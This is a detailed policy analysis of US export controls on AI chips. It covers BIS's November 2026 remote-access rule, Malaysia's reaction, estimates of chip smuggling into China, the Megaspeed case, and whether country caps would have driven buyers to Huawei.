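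Suppose the company now orders 1,000 more H100s for a new hall that will serve only Australian customers. Even without Chinese customers there, its supplier needs a license because the chips are going to Singapore. If the new hall is linked to the old one, the supplier should also ask about the start-up, since BIS would count the computing power that Chinese customers use across both halls.

An American competitor next door could receive the same 1,000 chips without a license if it had no significant Chinese business and the supplier filed its reports. For a competitor in Germany, the supplier would not need to file those reports. But both competitors would need a license to provide the start-up with 1,000 H100s.

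The result would differ if the Singapore company had already been renting 1,000 H100s to the start-up before November 19. It would have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a license, reduce the start-up's share to about 750 chips, or stop renting to it. If it did nothing, BIS might find it hard to fine the company for the old arrangement, but it could deny the license for the 1,000 new chips. A cloud company has to keep replacing its hardware, so that denial could cost it more than losing the start-up as a customer.

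### A BIS rule that BIS said others wrote

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule, it said that the National Security Council, which advises the president, and the Treasury had directed the work and written the text. The statement was unusual because export rules normally come from BIS, while the Treasury is better known for financial sanctions.

Stan reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told The Next Web that they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS did not explain why it had mentioned the rule's authors. It may have wanted to show that the White House stood behind the rule, or to distance its own staff from a text they had not chosen. Mentioning them does not by itself make the rule less valid, because BIS issued it under its own authority.

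It could still matter in practice. The rule names BIS employees as contacts, so companies with questions about linked data centers or indirect access have to ask them. They may then have to consult the Treasury and the National Security Council about what its drafters meant. BIS also has to process the license applications, many of which probably have the same February deadline.

BIS released the rule days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of the company's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the rule as closing a loophole that had let Chinese companies use advanced chips remotely. The affair may have hastened publication, but it can't have prompted the remote-access plan, which the press had reported in August.

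### Malaysia's response

Malaysia's data centers have attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On November 18, the day before the rule took effect, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said operators should comply with it.

The Malaysian government asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the treatment of data centers that provide services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The rule is hardest to apply to these data centers because most cloud companies rent computing capacity to others, and some of their customers rent it out again. The ministry planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once the United States officially communicated its requirements, Malaysiakini's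 *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported that companies also wanted clearer guidance and support with the stricter licensing.

By December 1, the minister, Johari, had told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the US controls without knowing who was importing the chips, and had asked the United States for the companies' names (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) also reported that the authorities lacked proper records of chip customers.

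This complaint is reasonable because BIS had threatened to punish countries that tolerate evasion. The new rule should gradually produce much of the information Malaysia wants. License applications will name most non-American buyers, and sellers' reports will cover the American ones. But these records will contain little about chips that arrived before November 2026, and US law generally keeps license applications confidential unless officials decide that releasing them is in the national interest.

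Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer position. He accepted the US rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He also said Malaysia had to consider the American companies investing in its semiconductor industry.

That position is hard to reconcile with the rule. BIS excluded American buyers from the license requirement for Malaysia, so the requirement applies to Malaysian companies and investors from all other countries. Even if Malaysia welcomes a Chinese or Japanese data center, it cannot make BIS license the chips. Anwar may have meant only that Malaysia would not add its own restrictions, in which case the two governments disagree less.

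The positions of the governments of Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are unclear. Singapore's companies face the same disadvantage against American competitors as Malaysia's, and Brazil might reasonably ask why it is the only country on the list outside Southeast Asia.

### Comments until January 19, 2027

BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act to issue the 132-page rule without first asking the public for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It did the same with the Diffusion Rule. Both were interim final rules, which an agency can put into effect before it considers comments. BIS gave the public four months to comment on the Diffusion Rule but only about two months, until January 19, 2027, to comment on the new one.

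Before then, companies that already serve Chinese customers can ask BIS to raise the threshold, change how it counts linked sites, or give existing services more time. But their deadline for obtaining a license is only 29 days after comments close, and BIS has not promised to answer the comments by then. A provider that waits to see whether BIS softens the rule could miss that deadline.

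## Would country limits have kept frontier AI training out of China's reach?

In the preamble to the Diffusion Rule, BIS argued for country limits in five steps:

1. Developers need large clusters of advanced chips to train the most capable AI models.
2. Chinese companies get around the controls on China by buying chips in other countries, for example through foreign subsidiaries.
3. The risk of theft, diversion or misuse differs between countries, and it matters most where someone has enough chips for frontier training.
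4. A worldwide license requirement lets BIS see where large quantities of chips go and who uses them, and stop suspicious sales.
5. BIS should therefore allow large clusters only in low-risk places or under strict security.

BIS expected some leaks, writing that some risk remains even when a validated company in an allied country owns the chips. It also wanted to gain time for experts to study each generation of models before the largest clusters spread around the world.

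Later evidence strongly supports the claim that chips reach China through other countries. Country caps would probably have made the largest smuggling operations harder. They would have done much less to limit Chinese companies' renting of chips abroad, which appears to give China more computing power than smuggling does.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, did this in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its median estimate for 2024 is 140,000 smuggled chips, in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

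The CNAS researchers simulated two ways of smuggling chips into China. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company in a third country, order chips in bulk and pass some of them on. The researchers gave each unknown, such as the number of front companies, a range of plausible values and ran the simulation many times with values drawn from those ranges.

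The research group Epoch AI published a newer and higher estimate in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two calculations:

- **Chips leaving legitimate supply chains.** Epoch added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the figure for allegations that might be false and raised it for smuggling that nobody had detected. The median was 530,000.
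- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the estimated sales of each one. The median was 700,000.

The result depends heavily on how much smuggling is detected. Epoch assumed a detection rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. At 80%, the 282,000 known H100-equivalents would imply a total of about 350,000. At 10%, they would imply 2.8 million, before any discount for false allegations.

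ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, which falls between the other two estimates, with a range from about 194,000 to 1.3 million. The agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch borrowed part of CNAS's method. ChinaTalk also raised its estimate for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single criminal case.

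Trade statistics provide more independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers have more reason to deceive Malaysian customs than Chinese customs, because selling these chips is legal in China. But the gap could also have an innocent explanation, because countries often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they go next. If a server made in Malaysia reaches China through another country, China can record it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records it as an export to the other country.

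Researchers can document only far smaller quantities shipment by shipment. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS counted only chips that the available records named explicitly, so its figures are a minimum.

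Smugglers have probably brought hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents into China. Even Epoch's low estimate of 290,000 is almost six times the three-year cap that a Tier 2 country would have had.

### Criminal cases

By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, according to the Department of Justice (2026). The largest case concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. As Epoch describes the indictment, they allegedly sent $2.5 billion of servers to an intermediary company that could not have stored or used so many. Prosecutors say most of the servers went on to China, but they give a dollar figure only for April and May 2025 ($510 million).

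The proven quantities are much smaller than the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list. Most of the list consists of allegations that no court has yet decided. Epoch's figure of 1,776 H100s for a company called Hao Global comes from a plea deal, but that is less than 1% of the total.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, became one of Southeast Asia's largest buyers of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company that month and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

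Greenwood and Cameron (2026) report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. Megaspeed has promised to cooperate with US authorities, according to Scripps News' *Company linked to Nvidia CEO affair pledges cooperation* (2026). The United States has put the company on the Entity List, an administrative decision that does not establish guilt. No charges against Megaspeed were public as of December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

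The main allegation is that many of Megaspeed's chips are missing. According to press reports cited by Epoch, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. Epoch estimates that the other 50,000 have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. Some could have been in transit or at sites Nvidia had not checked, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

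Megaspeed's ownership is also in dispute. Senator Tom Cotton (2025), relying on a New York Times report, called it a spin-off of a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. C4ADS writes only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. If the company did have a Chinese parent, its suppliers needed licenses from November 2023 onward. McQue reports a separate suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to its chips, which in most cases would have been legal at the time.

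Commerce's investigation of Megaspeed stalled after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened, according to a New York Times report that Stanciuc (2026) summarizes in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that several departments had for months supported putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026).

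Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also said that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia's defense is that it did not know. One senator has asked for the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

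### What the caps would have changed

Without validated status, Megaspeed would have needed licenses under the Diffusion Rule to bring large quantities of chips into Malaysia. If its 136,000 processors were at least as powerful as H100s, they would have amounted to nearly three times the country's cap. BIS already had suspicions in 2024, but Nvidia could keep selling until it decided to stop or the government told it to. The best argument for a worldwide license requirement is that the seller has to wait for approval, so BIS can block a doubtful sale without first proving who owns the buyer.

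The requirement would have come too late for Megaspeed, because Nvidia cut it off only a month after the compliance date. The caps could only have prevented another company from doing the same.

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for 89% of the H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of alleged diversion. This supports BIS's focus on large quantities, although investigators may find large operations more easily than small ones. A front company that ordered 50,000 H100s for one Tier 2 country would have used up that country's entire cap and surely attracted attention.

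Small smugglers would have had an easier time. Some sellers in China told reporters they handled dozens of chips a month or orders of 200 to 300. Front companies could have used the exception for small orders, which required a signed certificate but no license. CNAS describes smugglers who label shipments as tea or toys, so having to sign a false certificate would have been little obstacle. Larger smugglers could also have moved to a Tier 1 country, which had no cap.

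The cases support BIS's view that risk differs between countries, but they don't match its tiers well. The known routes run mainly through Southeast Asia, and C4ADS also found shipments through India. None of these studies reports a route through Poland or Switzerland, which would have had the same cap as Malaysia.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk tried to add up all the computing power available to Chinese companies, with these results:

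| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Remote access to chips outside China | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

Remote access is the largest source and the least certain. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would give a figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. A separate ChinaTalk article estimated China's total from what its companies need and reached almost the same 2.8 million, but this does not confirm the rental figure.

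Individual deals are easier to establish. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, describes two that became public in late 2025:

- The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center.
- Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 34,000 H100-equivalents.

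The Diffusion Rule would have affected these deals differently. The Indonesian data center would have needed a license, but its chips would have taken up only about a tenth of Indonesia's cap. BIS could have made the license conditional on whom the data center served, although the rule did not require it to. The Japanese company could have bought its chips without a license if it kept them in Japan. It would only have had to promise that Tencent would not use them to train a model with 10^26 operations or more. With that many chips, Tencent could have repeated DeepSeek-V3's training run in about three days and still been far below that limit.

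The caps would have reduced renting indirectly by leaving Southeast Asian data centers with fewer chips to rent out, but the reduction might have been modest. Three American cloud companies, each with a million H100-equivalents worldwide and universal VEU status, could together have placed 210,000 in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese customers for running models or training smaller ones. BIS closed more of this gap with the 12 million TPP threshold in its November 2026 rule.

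Renting chips abroad has practical limits. Chinese technology companies are not allowed to send private data out of the country, so they have to customize a model for a Chinese client's data inside China, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Distance is a small problem for other training. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and planned to bring the finished models home. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of communication delays. That is probably wrong for a single large site, where the chips need fast connections to one another but not to China. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced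 models.

### Does frontier training still need one large cluster?

Critics can point to DeepSeek, which trained a strong model with about 3% of the operations that BIS set as its threshold for controlling model weights. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that China's chip shortage probably encouraged such efficiency. If so, tighter limits might have encouraged further efficiency gains.

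Defenders of the limits can fairly reply that a developer with ten times as many chips can copy an efficient method and use it at ten times the scale. More efficient methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, but they don't remove the advantage of a larger cluster. Shortages still hold Chinese developers back, according to Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, which cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry.

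Developers can also train one model at several sites. Google has said it trained its first Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centers. The main difficulty is keeping the copies of the model synchronized. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes. Sending that over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 160 seconds, so sites that exchanged everything after each 30-second training step would spend most of their time waiting. If they exchanged once an hour, they would lose less than 5% of their time, though the model might learn less from each step.

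In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of BIS's threshold, so it is weak evidence about frontier training. Google's example is stronger, but Google owns fast connections between its sites. A Chinese developer that rented 10,000 chips in each of five countries could probably still have trained a frontier model, though more slowly and with more difficulty. Country caps would not have prevented this arrangement, because BIS planned to count chips separately in each country.

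A developer can avoid some of the training cost through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model, to make much smaller models better at reasoning. A company in China could do the same with an American model's outputs if it had online access to the model, which the Diffusion Rule did not restrict. But distillation mainly helps a developer follow whoever is ahead, because someone still has to train the stronger model first.

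The growth of inference, or running models after training, is a more serious problem for BIS's argument. Each group of chips can serve its own users, so 100 sites with 1,000 chips each can do roughly the same work as one site with 100,000. Reasoning models use more computing power for each answer, and their training consists largely of running the model on practice problems, which developers can also divide between sites. This makes scattered smuggled chips more useful than if only traditional training mattered. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up about 6% of China's inference capacity and 10% of its training capacity in 2024, with wide ranges for both.

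A cap on the total number of chips limits inference however the chips are arranged, but BIS's conditions on renting did not restrict ordinary inference for Chinese customers.

Chinese developers remained behind despite smuggling and renting chips. Huawei's data center in Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, according to Epoch. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that in November 2026, US senators cited estimates that China's best models were six to nine months behind America's. These gaps suggest large clusters still matter. However, they existed without country caps in force, so they are better evidence for controls on China itself than for caps on other countries.

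### Could BIS have run a worldwide system?

According to CNAS, BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, of which about $55 million was for enforcement. The White House had asked Congress to raise the total to $313 million. CNAS estimated that the smugglers in just three reported cases probably made more than twice the enforcement budget in profit.

The number of license applications might have been manageable. BIS has fewer than 600 employees and typically handles around 40,000 applications a year for all controlled goods. It expected the Diffusion Rule to add 800 filings, an increase of about 2%. That estimate may have been too low, but ownership of AI chips is concentrated. By Epoch's estimate, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. With validated status, they would not have needed a license for each shipment.

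Checking what happened after a sale would have been much harder. BIS would have had to verify certificates from potentially many small buyers, inspect data centers and notice when chips disappeared. It opened the Megaspeed investigation in 2024 but did not inspect the company until June 2025. Inspections can also fail. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS told a House committee that smugglers who expected an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

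Critics can reasonably say that BIS would have spent time on applications from Poland and Portugal that it needed for Malaysia and Singapore. Defenders can reasonably answer that an agency with few investigators benefits most when buyers have to provide information before they get the chips. A worldwide requirement would have made large suspicious orders easier to find, but BIS would still have had few inspectors to follow them up.

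### Other tools

BIS could have obtained much of the same information without requiring a license. CNAS proposed that exporters notify BIS whenever they ship a controlled chip abroad, and that owners notify it when they sell one. BIS could then trace chips through several owners, which a license for the first sale does not guarantee. But notification alone would not let BIS refuse a sale.

Other tools deal with particular ways around the controls:

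| Tool | Front company that ships chips to China | Chinese company that rents chips abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Country cap | Limits large orders in Tier 2 | Reduces the supply of chips to rent |
| Headquarters test for buyers | Works only if someone discovers the real owner | No effect if the data center's owner is not Chinese |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Little effect | Works if the provider can identify the real customer |
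| Chips that report their location | Can reveal that a chip has moved | No effect, because the chip stays where it should be |

**Customer checks** address the largest source in ChinaTalk's estimate. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring them in January 2024 but did not finalize it. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would let BIS regulate remote access directly, including to chips inside the United States. Tan warns that customers can hide behind shell companies or split their work between providers. Tan also describes a case for leaving some access open, because US intelligence agencies may learn about Chinese AI from its use of American clouds, and because the United States can threaten to cut off the service later. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim make a similar argument in a CNAS publication, saying that the United States should rent chips to China instead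 of selling them.

The headquarters test applies to a company wherever it operates, so it doesn't restrict Polish buyers because of what Chinese ones might do. Its weakness is that front companies are set up to hide their real owners. Megaspeed's ownership is still unclear to the public after two years of investigation.

Location checks would have dealt most directly with smuggling. CNAS proposed software that lets a chip's owner periodically prove that the chip is not in China. If 5,000 chips in a Malaysian data center stopped responding, BIS would know which site to inspect and which seller had supplied it. Some unresponsive chips would only be broken or switched off, but that would be unlikely to explain thousands at once. With these checks, BIS could have allowed buyers in low-risk countries more chips and still learned quickly if the chips were moved out.

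BIS needs a legal way to require location checks, and CNAS suggested making them a condition of export licenses. A worldwide license requirement could therefore have been more useful for spreading these checks than for enforcing caps. Since November 2026, BIS has been able to impose this condition on licenses for Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries it added. American companies there generally need no license, so BIS would need another way to cover them.

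## Would limits on US chips have sent buyers to Chinese suppliers?

Country caps might have cost American companies customers, whether or not they kept chips out of China. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, warns that extending chip controls to third countries would "accomplish little except isolating U.S. companies" from the global market. Applied to the Diffusion Rule, the objection has four premises:

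1. Countries under the caps want more chips than the caps allow.
2. China can supply the difference.
3. Buyers who switch to Chinese chips stay with them.
4. The United States therefore loses revenue and influence.

Only a few countries were likely to want more than 50,000 H100-equivalents by 2027. Companies were planning sites of that size in India and Malaysia. Egypt is more typical. Its first large AI data center will start with 20 megawatts, according to *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026). That is enough power for about 14,000 H100s, less than a third of the 50,000 cap.

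Validated end users would have met some of the remaining demand. The buyers most likely to turn to China were large local developers that could not or would not meet BIS's security conditions.

### How many chips Huawei could have supplied

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output for 2025 differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the year's production at about 800,000. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025.

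| Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents if all were 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, 2025 | At most 200,000 | 158,000 |
| Bloomberg, 2025 | About 300,000 | 237,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, 2025 | About 800,000 | 633,000 |
| Bloomberg, plan for 2026 | About 600,000 | 475,000 |

The sources probably disagree partly because they counted different things. SemiAnalysis included chips that Huawei assembled from a stockpile of silicon made by TSMC, while Kessler was describing production capacity. Bloomberg's figures cover only the 910C. The conversions for 2025 are somewhat too high because Huawei was still selling the weaker 910B.

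Even the highest estimate, 633,000 H100-equivalents, would not have been enough for the largest projects. Google's planned hub in Visakhapatnam could power about 700,000 H100s. Matching that would take about 885,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, more than the company planned to make for all its customers in 2026. But the estimate is nearly 13 times one country's cap, so Huawei could have equipped several mid-sized foreign projects if the Chinese government had been willing to divert chips from Chinese developers.

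Those developers already want more than Huawei can make. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand. Huawei's chip revenue was on course to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026), a summary of a Fox News story. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) relays a claim by Huawei's Eric Xu that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. The claim rests on Huawei's own data, and it is weak evidence of what buyers elsewhere would choose, because US controls and Chinese policy both limit Nvidia's sales in China.

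The November 2026 rule has further increased demand inside China. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia hardware and rented Nvidia computing power to Chinese suppliers, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of theirs too. This is the clearest case so far of US limits sending buyers to Chinese chips, but according to the same report, Chinese factories cannot keep pace with orders, and three of Reuters' sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. The start-up Moonshot AI warned that losing access to overseas computing power could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year.

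If Chinese companies with strong political reasons to buy Chinese chips cannot get enough of them, a Malaysian or Indian company would probably have had to wait as well.

### How Ascend chips compare with Nvidia's

The table uses the manufacturers' published or announced specifications. Rubin is Nvidia's 2026 generation. The Ascend 960's figure comes from specifications Huawei announced in 2025. Huawei plans to sell the chip in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

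| Chip | Approximate TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 0.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 8,000 | 0.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | 16,000 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 8.9 |

The Ascend 950 has a lower TPP than the older 910C, which combines two processors in one package. Huawei still ranks one version, the 950DT, above the 910C. The 950DT has more and faster memory, which TPP does not measure.

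Chris McGuire, who favors strict export controls, compared the two companies in a report for the Council on Foreign Relations. According to Tom's Hardware, McGuire combined performance data with the limits of China's leading chip factory and estimates of production volume, and found that Huawei was falling further behind. The gap could reach a factor of 17 by the second half of 2027, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Council*. Huawei has since moved up the release of the 960's training version by three quarters, but this would do little to narrow the gap in late 2027 because the chip was already due by then.

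Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. One of its systems connects 384 of its 910C chips to reach 4.8 million TPP, compared with 2.6 million for 72 Nvidia B200s. The Huawei system uses about four times as much electricity. A buyer in the Gulf with cheap power might accept that, but the design also uses up scarce chips quickly.

### What foreign buyers have done

Huawei still had no confirmed foreign sale of Ascend chips in late August 2026, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). In 2025 it offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand of its second-best model, the 910B, because it was making too few of its best, the 910C.

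In **Egypt**, Huawei bid to supply 2,008 chips within 12 months, and Washington encouraged American companies to compete. Nieuws.nl's *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia* (2026) reported that on September 9, a week after China's president visited Cairo, the Egyptian communications minister announced a $1 billion data center with Nvidia technology, the 20-megawatt project that Williams describes. Huawei's bid was for separate government data centers, so it is unclear whether Egypt also turned Huawei down. Even so, the first phase of the Nvidia project has room for about 14 times the computing power that Huawei offered.

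Malaysia, by contrast, was considering Huawei's Ascend 910C for its government AI project in September 2026, while the Ascend 950 was still in limited production, Stan reports. A person familiar with the discussions said the government regarded the decision as purely commercial, according to Сизов's (2026) Ukrainian translation of Bloomberg's report.

A cap would not necessarily have affected either project. If Malaysia spent its entire $494 million on H100s at $30,000 each, it would get about 16,000, a third of its old allocation. Malaysia was interested in Huawei even though it could buy from Nvidia, since BIS was not enforcing a license requirement for ordinary Malaysian buyers at the time. One reason for the interest is that the project is meant to give the country more control over its data. Critics of the caps can fairly answer that the United States should be least willing to refuse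 chips to a country already considering Huawei.

Malaysia may now provide a better test of whether limits on US chips send buyers to Chinese suppliers. Nvidia has reportedly told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to halt deliveries to every country on BIS's November 2026 list except Brazil (Tanner, *Nvidia's manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA*). Huawei has also reportedly been considering deploying its Ascend AI chips in Latin America (Patrick 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). If buyers in these countries choose Huawei in the next year, the objection will be much stronger than it was in 2025.

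### Would buyers have stayed with Huawei?

Nvidia's software makes its customers reluctant to switch to other chips. Developers usually write AI programs first for CUDA, the programming platform that Nvidia released in 2007. Moving a program to Huawei's Ascend chips can mean rewriting the parts that control the hardware, tuning them again for speed, and finding new errors. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips in 2025 and went back to Nvidia's after repeated failures. DeepSeek kept using Ascend chips for inference, where switching is easier because the program has less to do and the model no longer changes.

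Epoch AI found that developers had trained more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. Software is part of the explanation, but Epoch AI thought the most important reason was probably China's inability to make enough chips.

Switching to Huawei would also make it harder for a customer to return to Nvidia. A Malaysian cloud company that had trained its engineers on Huawei's software and adapted its programs would have a reason to buy Ascend chips again. Brookings adds that Huawei has sold many "edge devices" (equipment outside data centers), which could encourage buyers to build AI systems entirely from Huawei products. It expects this to happen if American chips lose their lead or become only slightly better than Huawei's, but expects the United States to remain the preferred supplier while its chips are clearly better.

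Mobile networks, where many countries found Huawei's equipment expensive to replace, are a common but only partly convincing comparison for AI chips. New antennas have to work with the rest of a network, whereas a data center owner can fill one hall with Huawei's Ascend chips and the next with Nvidia's. AI chips also become outdated in about five years, so owners have regular chances to change supplier. A buyer that switched to Huawei in 2026 might well have stayed for one generation of chips, but there is little reason to assume it would have stayed permanently.

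The risk of sending buyers to Chinese suppliers would have grown with time. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies is working toward self-sufficiency of over 70% across the semiconductor industry by 2028. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that US officials should take such predictions seriously. The allocations ran only through 2027, and renewing them after that would have been riskier than introducing them.

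### Lost revenue

If the caps had blocked a sale in 2025, Nvidia could almost certainly have sold the chips to another buyer and lost no money. Nvidia said in November that its chips for cloud companies were sold out, and Microsoft expected to be short of computing capacity until at least mid-2026. If a cap had stopped a Malaysian developer from buying 60,000 H100s at $30,000 each, and Microsoft had bought them at the same price, Nvidia would still have received $1.8 billion.

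However, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power. If other large buyers had the same problem, chips that the caps kept out of Malaysia might have sat in warehouses for a while, and Nvidia's customers might have slowed their orders.

The 2025 chip shortage might not have lasted throughout 2027. Once Nvidia could make more chips than uncapped buyers wanted, each blocked sale would have reduced its total sales. American cloud companies could have lost business even during the shortage, because universal VEU status let them place no more than 7% of their computing power in any one Tier 2 country. They could have built data centers elsewhere, but not always for the same customers.

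For the first year or two, then, the revenue argument against the caps was weak for Nvidia and somewhat stronger for the cloud companies.

### Could the caps have increased US influence?

Defenders of the Diffusion Rule expected it to strengthen American influence. Lennart Heim, then at the research organization RAND, argued in January 2025 that the United States could use its lead in chips to build a global AI industry around its own security standards. On this view, a country such as India would have found the cap too small and Huawei's supply too limited, so its data center owners would have applied for validated status and its government would have given security assurances.

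BIS never enforced the caps, so there is no direct evidence of whether they would have sent buyers to Chinese suppliers. The Gulf offers some indirect evidence, because exporters have needed licenses to send advanced chips there since 2023. In 2024, the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and accept security commitments as part of a deal in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

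Malaysia also responded to pressure in July 2025 by requiring permits for exports of American AI chips, while US officials were reportedly preparing to restrict sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

Buyers and governments will evidently accept conditions to get American chips. But the United States obtained these commitments through license requirements, or the prospect of them, without country caps. Malaysia's later interest in Huawei also suggests that a government can cooperate on export controls and still want a second supplier. The Diffusion Rule would have given governments another reason to want one, because BIS could revoke a national VEU's status if US relations with its government broke down.

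BIS's files may contain more direct evidence. Applications for validated status from early 2025 would show which owners were willing to accept the conditions. Correspondence with foreign governments would show what those governments offered, but neither source would show how many buyers had asked Huawei for a price instead.

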